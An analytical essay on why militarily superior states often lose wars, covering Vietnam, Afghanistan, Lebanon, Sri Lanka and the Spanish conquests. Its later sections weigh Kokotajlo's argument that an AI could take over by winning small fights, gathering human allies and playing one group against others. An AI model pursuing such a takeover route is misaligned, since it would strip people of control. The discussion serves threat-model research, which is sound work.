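Patricia Sullivan offers another explanation, based on the difference between aims that force alone can achieve and aims that need the target's compliance. A government can estimate how many aircraft it needs to destroy an army, but has more trouble estimating how much pain an opponent will bear before giving in. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, she found that strong states were more likely to enter long, costly and unsuccessful wars when they were uncertain what it would take to achieve their aims.

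This could explain the trend if strong states used to seize territory and now mostly try to change how other countries govern themselves. Sullivan's study with Michael Koch covers only wars since 1945, so it can't show whether aims changed this way. Nineteenth-century empires also needed people to pay taxes and obey officials, but they won most of their wars against guerrillas. The trend is therefore more likely to have arisen because people became harder to control than because states' aims changed.

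Foreign help makes a large difference to insurgents. Lyall and Wilson looked at whether insurgents received money or weapons from another state and whether they could shelter across a border. They estimate that after 1917, a state was 87 percent less likely to win against insurgents with both advantages than against insurgents with neither. Mountains made no clear difference, perhaps because a friendly neighboring country provides a better refuge.

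When Lyall and Wilson allowed for outside support, occupation, democracy and the state's resources all at once, the difference between the periods before and after 1918 barely shrank. Their measures of these factors are crude, so better ones might account for more of the difference. Outside support might help explain the trend if it became more common, and the creation of many new states gave insurgents more borders to retreat across.

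### The end of the empires

Some of the defeats after 1945 may have had little to do with how either side fought. Many European governments were coming to see colonies as more trouble than they were worth. The RAND Corporation's *Paths to Victory* excluded 12 of its 71 insurgencies from its statistical analysis because the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided their outcomes.

A similar adjustment to Arreguín-Toft's list removes eight failures by France, Britain and Portugal in wars of independence after 1950, along with Britain's victory in Kenya. The strong side's win rate for that half-century then rises from 48 percent to 57 percent. That is still far below its nineteenth-century rate, so the end of the empires seems to explain part of the decline but not most of it.

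Kenya also shows how hard it is to say who won. Britain had crushed the Mau Mau uprising by 1956, and Arreguín-Toft counts this as a victory for the strong side, but Kenya became independent seven years later.

### Finding people and making them comply

An army can destroy only what it can find. It can use aircraft and thermal sights to find a tank brigade, but a guerrilla without a uniform looks like everyone else, and the people who can identify him are mostly his neighbours, who take a risk by talking to soldiers. In Iraq, officers in the 101st Airborne Division noticed that tips declined towards the end of their tour, because informants expected the division to leave and didn't trust its replacement.

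An occupier's information therefore depends partly on local people's consent, or at least on their belief that the occupier will stay and protect them. This helps explain why several of the proposed causes occur together. When the public at home wants its troops back, local people have a reason not to cooperate. Without their cooperation the war takes longer, and the public becomes more impatient.

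Better technology has not usually broken this circle, and Lyall and Wilson wrote in 2009 that no technological shortcut could replace local knowledge. But their evidence concerns tanks and helicopters, which add firepower and mobility. A state that could monitor millions of conversations in the local language might identify insurgents without relying on local informants.

Nineteenth-century armies were seldom popular, but Lyall and Wilson think they won partly because they knew whom to punish and whom to reward, which made obedience the safer choice. If so, an edge in information could help an occupier more than the same edge in weapons, and an AI with that edge might need less consent than past occupiers did. The edge would not help much with aims that need willing cooperation, such as building a government that can survive after the troops leave.

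## Vietnam, Afghanistan, Lebanon and Sri Lanka in detail

The United States used more firepower in Vietnam than had been used in any earlier war, and it lost. In Afghanistan it overthrew the Taliban in about two months, but they were back in power 20 years later. Israel had far better weapons than Hezbollah in 2006 and got little of what it wanted. Sri Lanka's government, with a less advanced army than the United States or Israel, destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009.

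### Vietnam

The Geneva Accords of 1954 split Vietnam into a communist North and a non-communist South. Communist guerrillas in the South, the Viet Cong, fought with the North's help to overthrow the southern government. The United States wanted to leave behind a stable non-communist state that could survive without a large American force.

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes how wide the material gap was in Vietnam. The United States had over half a million troops there at the peak. It dropped twice as many tons of explosives as it had in the Second World War, about 230 kilograms for every inhabitant of South Vietnam. Four times as much fell on the South, which it was defending, as on the North.

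American troops usually won when the enemy stood and fought. In the Tet Offensive of 1968, communist forces captured the city of Hue but lost it after more than three weeks. They also attacked the Marine base at Khe Sanh for over two months, as Biddle and Friedman note in *The 2006 Lebanon Campaign and the Future of Warfare* (2008), and failed to overrun it. But the offensive persuaded many Americans that the war was far from over.

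Owens retells a story in which Pentagon analysts in 1969 fed a computer all their data on the two sides and asked when the United States would win. The printout read, "You won in 1964." The story sounds too neat to be true, but by what the analysts could count, the United States was winning.

In 1972, American bombers helped the South Vietnamese army stop a northern invasion led by tanks. American forces withdrew in January 1973. When the North invaded again in 1975, the United States didn't send the bombers back, and the South fell in under two months. American aid had also shrunk by then, so the lack of bombers may not fully explain the collapse. But air power had worked well against an army advancing in the open, and South Vietnam had come to depend on it.

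### What bombing did to South Vietnamese villages

Many Viet Cong were part-time fighters who lived in their own villages. American leaders hoped that bombing would wear the guerrillas down and frighten villagers out of supporting them. Sceptics thought it would kill civilians and drive others to join the guerrillas.

Planners bombed places where the guerrillas were already strong, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed villages can't show the effect of bombing. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by using the way American computers rounded numbers.

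American advisers answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. A mainframe computer combined the answers into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to a whole number, and merged them into a grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Planners considered the grade when they chose where to bomb.

Suppose two hamlets are identical except that one scores 4.49 on a component and the other 4.51. The computer rounds the first down to 4 and the second up to 5, so the first may get a B and the second an A. Nobody saw the unrounded scores, so nobody could adjust them to move a hamlet past the rounding cutoff.

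In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery fire was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. The average share was 28 percent. Dell and Querubin treated the extra bombing as if it were randomly assigned, then estimated how a hamlet would change if it went from no bombing to the average amount over the rest of the American war.

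| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Local guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political network active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

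The growth of the guerrilla squads matters most because their members were local. If only the roving units had grown, the bombing might just have moved existing fighters from one place to another. Bombing also led to more bombing, since a strike made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its grade and made planners more likely to target it again.

Several checks support the design. During a trial in 1969, the computer produced grades but nobody passed them to the planners, and hamlets below the thresholds received no extra bombing. Viet Cong attacks had been about equally common on both sides of the thresholds since 1964. Ground troops didn't respond to the grades straight away, so bombing was the first difference between the hamlets.

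The direction of the effects is much more certain than their size. The estimate for guerrilla squads is consistent with an increase of about 5 to 49 percentage points. Being below a threshold also raised bombing over the rest of the war by only 4.4 points. Bombing occurred in 26 percent of months on average, so estimating the effect of average bombing means scaling up the measured effect about sixfold.

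The estimates cover only hamlets that planners bombed because of their grade. Planners with detailed intelligence about a valuable target would have bombed it whatever its grade, and those strikes may have worked better. Dell and Querubin also cite a study by Jason Lyall, which found that in Chechnya, by contrast, insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages after Russian artillery shelled them.

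Poor accuracy was part of the problem in Vietnam. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common American bomber, landed more than 136 metres from the target, so a pilot could hit a village but not a chosen house. Modern guided bombs can hit the house, but the attacker still has to know who lives there.

Dell and Querubin also compared the US Marines, who commanded the northernmost region of South Vietnam, with the US Army, which commanded the region beside it. The Marines put small units into villages to work with local militias, built schools and provided medical care. The Army relied on large raids and heavy fire.

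Near the boundary, hamlets on the Marine side had fewer Viet Cong attacks, fewer armed guerrillas and better public services. In surveys over a wider area, people in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans. But the Viet Cong's political network was about equally active on both sides of the boundary, and operated in 87 percent of these hamlets on average. The Marines seem to have reduced the violence without removing the organisation that meant to govern after they left. Other differences between the two services may have contributed to these results, although their recruits had similar aptitude test scores.

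### Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States set out to destroy the group and overthrow the Taliban government that sheltered it. American bombing began on 7 October. A few hundred special forces soldiers and CIA officers joined the Northern Alliance, a group of Afghan militias that had lost most of the country to the Taliban, and directed air strikes on Taliban positions. Kabul fell on 13 November and Kandahar, the last Taliban stronghold, in early December.

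This is one of the best cases for a decisive capability edge. The militias had been losing for years, and the main change in October was the arrival of American aircraft. *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle 2002) describes a debate between enthusiasts, who wanted to make this "Afghan Model" the template for American defence planning, and critics, who thought it a product of local conditions.

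Biddle disagreed with both. He expected the model to work elsewhere, provided the United States had local allies whose training and equipment matched the enemy's. Without such allies, he argued, special forces and precision bombs couldn't guarantee a similar collapse against a resolute opponent.

His reason was that the enemy learned to hide. Early in the campaign, bombs destroyed Taliban troops who stood in plain view. But al-Qaeda fighters at Bai Beche in 2001 and in the Shah-i-Kot valley in 2002 used terrain and prepared positions well, much as the modern system requires. In the Shah-i-Kot, American surveillance found fewer than half of their positions before ground troops ran into them.

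Richard Andres, Craig Wills and Thomas Griffith disagreed in *Winning with Allies* (2005–06), arguing that air power could make up for an ally's lack of skill. In their account, defenders who gather to stop a ground attack are easy to bomb, but if they scatter to avoid the bombs, they are spread too thin to stop even a mediocre attacker. They pointed to northern Iraq in 2003, where lightly armed Kurdish fighters and American special forces beat much more heavily armed Iraqi units.

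Biddle replied that the Iraqis there were so poorly trained and motivated that the Kurds were at least their equals. He noted that Afghan militias had done badly against al-Qaeda's better fighters. The dispute is hard to settle because both views predict most of the victories of 2001, when militias with American support beat Taliban troops of roughly equal skill. The views predict different results only when unskilled allies fight skilled defenders, and there were few such battles. Those in eastern Afghanistan support Biddle's view, but the dilemma that Andres, Wills and Griffith describe is real, and it should get worse for defenders as sensors improve.

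Neither side disputes that the United States won in Afghanistan in 2001, but keeping a friendly government in power was harder. The Taliban regrouped, largely in Pakistan, and came back as insurgents. Over 20 years the United States provided nearly $90 billion for Afghan soldiers and police, who numbered about 300,000 on paper by 2021. In April 2021 President Biden announced that American troops would leave. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, before the last American troops had left.

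*What We Need to Learn* (2021), a review by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, criticised successive administrations for lacking a coherent strategy and for building institutions that Afghans couldn't sustain. In a 2022 review of the Afghan army's collapse, the inspector general named the American decision to withdraw as the most important cause. Afghan units relied on American air strikes, which had dropped from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and on foreign contractors to keep their own aircraft flying. The withdrawal also convinced many soldiers that they were going to lose.

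If the watchdog is right, American air power did a great deal to keep the government in place, so the defeat does not show that air power was useless. But 20 years of it did not produce an ally that could survive alone, which had also been the American aim in South Vietnam.

### Lebanon, 2006

Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia movement with its own armed force, captured two Israeli soldiers in a border ambush on 12 July 2006. The next morning the Israeli air force destroyed more than 50 of Hezbollah's long-range rocket launchers in 34 minutes. Israel flew about 5,000 strike missions during the 34-day war, but Hezbollah still fired some 4,000 rockets into Israel, including 220 on the last day. Most were short-range rockets fired from close to the border, and their launchers were easier to hide.

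Israel sent in ground troops, who met much tougher resistance than they expected. Biddle and Friedman interviewed 36 Israeli officers to find out how Hezbollah fought. They asked about things a soldier could observe directly, such as how long firefights lasted, how close the two sides got to each other and whether Hezbollah counterattacked.

Hezbollah's fighters sometimes held their ground, whereas guerrillas usually fire and run. At the Shaked outpost near the border, they exchanged fire with Israeli tanks and infantry for more than 12 hours, until the Israelis destroyed the position. At Bint Jubayl they fought pitched battles over more than four days. They hid mainly by using terrain and carefully camouflaged bunkers, and less by mixing with civilians. They let the first Israeli troops pass and opened fire on the larger groups behind them.

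Hezbollah's other skills were poor. Its rifle fire was inaccurate, and none of its counterattacks involved more than a platoon, a few dozen soldiers at most. When Israeli troops went around a position, the defenders usually stayed put or left instead of turning to face the new threat. Biddle and Friedman conclude that Hezbollah fought more like a conventional army than a guerrilla force, though it often fell short of what it attempted.

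They calculated that Hezbollah inflicted more Israeli casualties per fighter than any of the Arab states had in the wars of 1956, 1967, 1973 and 1982. The calculation depends on an uncertain estimate that Hezbollah had fewer than 7,000 fighters in southern Lebanon. Hezbollah was also defending bunkers it had prepared, while Arab armies had often attacked. The interviews were only with Israelis, who could see what Hezbollah did but had to infer its plans, and who may have been inclined to rate a troublesome enemy highly.

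Hezbollah relied on its weapons as well as its skill. Its crews could hit armoured vehicles with guided anti-tank missiles from four or five kilometres away, and these missiles caused over 50 of Israel's 119 military deaths. Crews used many missiles for few hits. In one attack near At Tayyibah, they fired more than a dozen at a formation of tanks and hit three, all stationary. Still, Israel's advantage on the ground was smaller than the two sides' budgets would suggest.

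Israel still won most of the fighting, in that it took positions in more than two dozen towns and killed an estimated 650 to 750 Hezbollah fighters. But it didn't recover the two soldiers alive or stop the rockets before the ceasefire, and Hezbollah kept its weapons. The border then stayed mostly quiet until 2023, so the damage may have deterred Hezbollah for a time.

Israel hurt Hezbollah far more in 2024 than in 2006. Its intelligence services blew up thousands of pagers that they had sold to the group through front companies, and its aircraft killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. In 2006 Israel had known much less about where to find Hezbollah's leaders. Better information seems to have made more difference than better tanks or bombs, although Israel also bombed far more heavily in 2024.

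### Biddle's theory of armed groups

Biddle developed the Lebanon findings into a general theory in his book *Nonstate Warfare* (2021), which examines five armed groups. According to New Books Network's summary, the theory predicts how conventionally a group fights from how much its leaders think is at stake and how strong its institutions are. Some armed groups already fight more conventionally than many states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' teaching guide, also titled *Nonstate Warfare*.

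Institutions matter because scattered fighters have to follow a common plan and trust that others will do their part. Hezbollah had an elected council that appointed a secretary-general and oversaw its political and military work. Biddle, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, holds that authority in Hezbollah came from a person's office more than from personality. A militia that revolves around one warlord may have the same missiles but be unable to coordinate the people who fire them.

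The theory explains how groups fight, not whether they win. A group that holds ground can stop an army for a while, but the army can also find and surround it more easily. This is roughly what happened to the Tamil Tigers, who were one of the most capable armed groups in the world.

### Sri Lanka, 1983 to 2009

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, wanted a separate state for the Tamil minority in the north and east of Sri Lanka. They governed territory and had artillery, a small navy and eventually a few light aircraft. India sent tens of thousands of troops against them in the late 1980s and withdrew without defeating them. In 2006 several analysts still thought neither side could win. By May 2009 the Sri Lankan army had destroyed the Tigers and killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran.

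In *Size Still Matters*, Lalwani (2017) attributes the government's victory mainly to its superior material resources. He divides the war into six periods and asks what best explains the government's changing results. This is a strong design because the enemy, the terrain and the cause of the war stayed much the same for 25 years, whereas comparisons between different wars can't hold them constant.

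The balance of forces changed a great deal in Sri Lanka's final campaign against the Tigers. An Indian think tank had forecast a bloody stalemate, assuming that the country's armed forces would grow by 8 percent a year, but by Lalwani's figures they grew by about 38 percent. The navy went from 39 patrol boats to 130, which mattered because the Tigers brought in weapons by sea.

Lalwani also assembled annual loss-exchange ratios, which were better for the government in years when it had a larger advantage in forces. The relationship was weaker but remained when he left out 2007 to 2009, the years of the great build-up. Skill, education and type of government explained the ratios less well than force advantage did. This conflicts with Biddle and Long's finding from battle data that troop numbers made no difference to the same kind of ratio.

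Other writers explain the victory differently. The Diplomat's *How Sri Lanka Won the War* (2015) treats it as a lesson in strategy. The Modern War Institute's *The Taming of the Tigers* (2017), which draws on field research by West Point cadets and staff, credits brute force that isolated and killed the Tigers' senior leaders. It also argues that the army had learned from decades of fighting.

These accounts are hard to separate because the army grew and improved at the same time, and both may be right. A larger army could hold the ground it had captured and keep attacking elsewhere, which better tactics alone wouldn't have allowed. The Tigers were also weaker after their eastern commander, known as Karuna, broke away in 2004 with many of his fighters. Estimates of the Tigers' strength in 2006 range from 15,000 to 25,000.

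The Sri Lankan data also have problems. Another dataset puts the growth of the armed forces at 14 percent a year instead of 38, and both sides had reasons to misreport casualties. The statistical comparison rests on only about 30 observations. But Biddle and Friedman's study of Hezbollah covers 34 days and relies on one side's memories, so the evidence from Sri Lanka that preponderance matters is at least as good as the evidence from Lebanon that skill matters.

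Sri Lanka's defeat of the Tamil Tigers is weaker evidence that a capability edge decides conflicts. The government won with more soldiers and more boats, and its weapons weren't far ahead of the Tigers'. The Tigers also tried to hold territory, which gave the army a front line to attack. The Americans seldom had one in Vietnam. The Tigers held territory to such an extent that some scholars class the conflict as a conventional war.

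The final offensive killed many civilians. *Can the Sri Lanka Army be Described as a Counterinsurgency Force?* (Pinney, 2014) contrasts the government's estimate of 9,000 deaths in the last phase with a United Nations figure of 40,000. A government more exposed to foreign pressure, or less willing to kill on that scale, might have had to stop the offensive.

### Battles, aims and control compared

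| War | Battles | Aims | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Vietnam | Won most large ones | Failed to create a lasting non-communist South | South Vietnam fell in 1975 |
| United States in Afghanistan | Won quickly in 2001 and won most later ones | Overthrew the Taliban, but failed to build a lasting government | Taliban returned in 2021 |
| Israel in Lebanon, 2006 | Won most, at a high cost | Mostly failed | Withdrew, and Hezbollah kept its weapons |
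| Sri Lankan government | Mixed results for two decades, then won | Destroyed the Tigers | Has kept it since 2009 |

The side with the better weapons won most of the battles in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Lebanon, so poor performance in battle doesn't explain the eventual outcomes. Sri Lanka's government had the smallest technological lead of the four but got the most lasting result. These cases show that winning battles with superior technology doesn't guarantee a lasting result, though four cases are too few to show how often it fails to produce one.

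Sri Lanka's government, unlike the Americans and Israelis, had nowhere to withdraw to. Mack described this difference in resolve, which also affected the people caught between the two sides. An Afghan policeman in 2021 had to think about who would be running his district the following year, whereas a Tamil villager in 2010 could be fairly sure that the army would still be there.

*Military Governance in Post-War Sri Lanka*, published by E-International Relations, describes an army that remains one of the world's largest more than a decade after the war, although the island has no land borders and faces no serious foreign threat. Much of the army is in the Tamil-majority north and east, where it controls territory and takes part in government. The United States could have kept more of Afghanistan by maintaining a similar military presence there indefinitely.

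## Small European forces in Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and his 168 Spanish soldiers captured the ruler of the Inca empire, which had 8 to 10 million inhabitants, or about 50,000 for every Spaniard. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and held the Aztec capital two years later. Far larger American forces could not gain comparable control in Vietnam. Some writers on AI treat the Spanish conquests as evidence that a small contender with a modest edge can take over a much larger society.

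### Kokotajlo's argument

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period. All three men had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked, and spent much of their time fighting their own countrymen.

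Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but soldiers in armour could still die, and powder ran short. Around the Indian Ocean, Afonso's enemies also had gunpowder, and sometimes more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo argues that equipment alone doesn't explain Cortés's conquest of Mexico. He imagines Cortés giving all of his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home, and doubts that they would have succeeded. He suggests that they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. But they would also have lacked ships bringing more men and horses from overseas, which could explain their failure instead.

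Kokotajlo was responding to people such as Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who he thought believed that taking over the world requires more power than everyone else combined. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk, he described takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", in which a conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies, and uses them to win a larger one. He concluded that an AI might take over without god-like technology, perhaps by advising one group of humans against the rest. He calls the history suggestive but not proof, and he had read only Wikipedia when he wrote the original article.

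### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

The Aztec empire was a network of city-states that paid tribute to Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. Tlaxcala, a state to the east, had resisted the empire for decades. It fought Cortés when he arrived in September 1519, then joined him. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (2021), an essay for Oxford University Press, that Tlaxcala supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country.

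The emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés and his allies into the capital that November. In the usual story, which Kokotajlo follows, Cortés soon took him hostage and ruled through him for months. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, thinks Cortés was instead a guest until about April 1520. She cites the historian Francis Brooks, who noted that Cortés made no effort during those months to tell anyone that he had won an empire. Cortés also had a legal motive for inventing an early surrender, since it made the Aztecs' later resistance count as rebellion against the Spanish king.

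That month Pánfilo de Narváez landed on the coast with a larger Spanish force and orders to arrest Cortés, who had sailed without permission. Cortés surprised and defeated him and took over his men. Meanwhile the Spaniards still in the capital massacred warriors at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out along the causeways across the lake. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans died.

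Tlaxcala took in the survivors. Over the following months smallpox spread through central Mexico, and about ten ships brought more men, horses and weapons. In April 1521 Cortés counted about 900 Spanish troops, 86 horses and 18 guns. His carpenters had also built 13 small warships to control the lake.

By Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies joined the siege, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Even at the lowest estimate for the allies, only about one besieger in 80 was Spanish. The city fell that August.

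Cortés began with 500 men, but by the decisive siege he led a force roughly the same size as the enemy's. This is evidence that a conqueror doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone else. It is less clear evidence that he can win while he remains weaker, since Cortés lost the city in 1520 when he tried to hold it with a much smaller army.

### Peru, 1532 to 1572

Pizarro had fewer men and faced a larger empire. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*, he had 260 soldiers on the coast in 1532, 62 of them on horseback. He left some in a new settlement there and went inland with the rest.

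According to Sheppard's *The Inca Civil War*, the Inca emperor Huayna Capac's sons Huascar and Atahualpa fought a civil war over the succession after he died. Atahualpa had just won, in 1532, and was camped with a large army near Cajamarca when Pizarro invited him to a meeting. He came into the town square with thousands of attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards hid in the surrounding buildings, opened fire, charged on horseback and took him prisoner. His army outside the town didn't attack, perhaps for fear of getting him killed.

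Inca officials kept obeying Atahualpa while he was captive, and he had them collect an enormous ransom in gold and silver. Pizarro executed him anyway in July 1533. The Spaniards then marched on Cuzco, the capital, with help from Inca factions and subject peoples who hated Atahualpa's side. They installed Manco, another of Huayna Capac's sons, as a puppet ruler.

Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco for months with a huge army. His forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but fewer than 200 Spaniards, with their native allies, held the city. Manco withdrew to the forested mountains, where he and his successors kept an independent state until 1572. World History Encyclopedia's interview with the writer Kim MacQuarrie describes this as a 36-year guerrilla war.

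Cajamarca is better evidence for Kokotajlo's argument than anything in Mexico, because Pizarro won there without a large coalition. But he had captured only the emperor, Atahualpa, and Spain needed four decades, many more soldiers and a great deal of Inca help to secure control of Peru.

### The Indian Ocean, 1507 to 1515

Portugal wanted to control the spice trade by holding the ports that merchant ships had to pass. Its commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510, lost it within months and retook it before the end of the year. In 1511 he captured Malacca, which commanded the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515.

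Kokotajlo is wrong that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513. That year Afonso failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, after his men's scaling ladders broke under their weight. An attack on Calicut, the great pepper port of southern India, had also failed in 1510. Without Aden, the Portuguese could not close the Red Sea, and spices continued to reach Europe through Egypt.

Portuguese ships carried heavy guns and were very hard for local fleets to beat. Portugal used them to make merchants buy passes and seized the cargo of those who sailed without one. The ships also helped Portugal take and hold ports, because they could bombard a port during the attack and supply it afterwards. The Portuguese had no comparable advantage inland and made few conquests there.

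The political scientist Jason Sharman doubts that Europeans had much of a military lead anywhere in this period. In *Myths of military revolution* he notes that the factors historians usually credit for Europe's rise, such as new gunpowder tactics, were absent from its overseas expeditions. He explains European expansion before the Industrial Revolution by local support and, above all, by deference to powerful Asian and African states. In *Empires of the Weak* he adds that Europeans gained supremacy at sea largely by default. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a favourable review of the book, points out that the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese were building vast land empires while Europeans did so only in the Americas.

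Europeans often had to defer to Asian powers. According to HistoryNet, only the best European generals of the time, with their full armies, would have had a chance in the great Japanese battles of 1575 and 1600, and China was too strong to challenge on its own ground. Chinese fleets drove off Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522. The Portuguese settled in Macau in the 1550s with Chinese permission and paid rent.

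Sharman may underrate the ships, since a lead at sea counts even if the great land powers didn't contest it. But his argument limits what we can conclude from Afonso's career. A small force with slightly better technology took some valuable ports, but it did not take over India, Persia or China, or try to.

### Weapons and horses

Townsend thinks the Spaniards' technological advantage in Mexico was large enough to ensure that Europeans would win eventually. Spanish crossbows and guns could pierce the Aztecs' cotton armour from a distance. Aztec archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard with a gun, but their arrows did little against steel. Three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Cortés recorded only one Spanish death during a campaign that lasted several weeks and included many battles in open country.

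The military historian John Guilmartin reached a similar view of Peru in a 1991 essay, *The Cutting Edge*. He stressed that Spanish weapons were far better than Inca ones, and thought horses and steel mattered more than guns. After reading more history, Kokotajlo also ranked horses first and guns low, though he thought the warships on the lake might have been essential to the siege of Tenochtitlan.

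People had used horses and iron weapons for thousands of years before the Spanish brought them to Mexico and Peru. A Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. The Spanish advantage was modest only in comparison with that of the self-replicating robots in some AI scenarios. On an open field it was enormous, probably larger than the Coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, since Iraq also had tanks.

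Kokotajlo replies that the armour can't have made the Spaniards invincible, because many of them exchanged it for Aztec cotton, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. They also came close to annihilation several times. The two accounts are compatible if the value of the weapons depended on the terrain. The Spaniards suffered their worst losses on narrow causeways and in gorges, where horses couldn't charge. On at least two occasions, ambushes in narrow passages killed more than 40 of them. Manco's soldiers destroyed the Spanish relief columns in mountain passes, partly by rolling boulders down on them. Biddle's theory would predict this pattern.

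### Disease

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, objected that Kokotajlo had overlooked the main cause, which was disease. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox and other Old World diseases, while Native Americans had none. By some estimates these diseases eventually killed 90 percent or more of the native population. Barnett argued that the lesson for AI was about pandemics, not small advantages in weapons or cunning. He also pointed out that Europeans took far longer to conquer most of Africa, whose people had immunity to the same diseases.

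Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had no help from disease. He also argued that even if an epidemic had cut the Native Americans' strength by 90 percent, the Spaniards would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett thought this arithmetic misleading, because a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people may stop functioning altogether. Kokotajlo partly conceded and added the qualification "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his article. After reading three long history books, he withdrew the qualification and said his original claims were correct.

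The 90 percent figure misled both of them, because deaths on that scale took many decades and several epidemics. Only the smallpox outbreak of 1520 matters for the conquest of Mexico. Brooks called it a mild attack with little lasting effect. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, checked this against a wide range of Spanish and native texts and found that Brooks had misread his sources. McCaa thinks the death rate was several times higher than in European outbreaks but lower than one-half, and he doesn't try to choose between a fifth, a quarter and a third.

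Narváez's expedition brought smallpox to the coast in the spring of 1520, and it reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. By then Cortés had already won over Tlaxcala, entered the city and been driven out. Smallpox therefore can't explain how he first got in, but it may help explain why his next attempt to take the city succeeded.

McCaa shows how the smallpox epidemic affected politics as well as population. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after 80 days in power. New Aztec rulers normally raided subject towns to confirm the towns' loyalty, but his young successor, Cuauhtemoc, had no time to do so. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies, including Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had argued for standing by him. But Cortés survived, and by his own account towns that had lost their chiefs asked him to choose new ones.

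In Peru, an epidemic that was probably smallpox arrived years before Pizarro. It seems to have killed Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, which set off the civil war. Pizarro therefore faced a ruler whom half the empire regarded as a usurper. A conqueror can't count on arriving at such a moment, though Kokotajlo can fairly say that empires often have succession wars without an epidemic.

Before reading further, Kokotajlo wrote down predictions, which he later scored. He concluded that without the epidemic Cortés would have had more than a 10 percent chance of winning, and possibly more than 50 percent. This is more cautious than his statement that the original claims were correct. It also depended partly on his belief that Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived, an account that Townsend and Brooks reject. His main source was William Prescott's history from the 1840s, which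 relied heavily on Spanish chronicles.

### Allies and divided empires

Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues against the idea that a handful of Spaniards conquered the Americas. He writes that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that many native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a 2004 review in Times Higher Education, complained that earlier historians had already debunked most of the seven myths. This suggests that historians don't much dispute the importance of allies.

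The allies had their own aims. Tlaxcala wanted to break the power of Tenochtitlan, and Carballo argues that Tlaxcala's leaders misjudged what would replace it. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually took tribute and left the losers to run their own affairs, but Spain meant to rule directly and to change people's religion. Tlaxcala did keep partial self-government for the rest of the century, which was more than most of Spain's new subjects got. Its soldiers later fought in Spanish campaigns from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.

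Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or lost without allies, but she thinks technology kept the allies loyal. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala made peace. Moctezuma offered a year's relief from tribute to towns that stayed loyal to him, but this was worth little to people who expected armoured horsemen to attack the next morning. During the final siege, the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about 40 Spaniards, and many allies went home. They returned around the time another ship arrived with powder and crossbows.

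If she is right, it makes little sense to ask whether allies or weapons mattered more, because the weapons attracted the allies who turned a raiding party into an army. But a few more defeats might have convinced the allies that they had joined the losing side, and the Spaniards would then have been 900 men in a hostile country.

The empires were also easy to divide because so few people had a stake in them. Only about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled the whole Inca empire, roughly one inhabitant in 80 to 100 (Lakeman 2025, *Conquest of the Incas*). Millions of their subjects were used to obeying a small foreign elite, and some had been conquered within living memory. The Spaniards could replace that elite without first building a system of rule.

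### Deception and experience

Pizarro's small numbers probably helped him at Cajamarca. Atahualpa had just won a civil war and had little reason to fear 168 strangers. An army of 10,000 would have met his soldiers in the mountain passes long before it reached him. This kind of deception works best for a contender nobody takes seriously, and it is hard to repeat. Manco raised an army once he had seen how the Spaniards treated their puppets.

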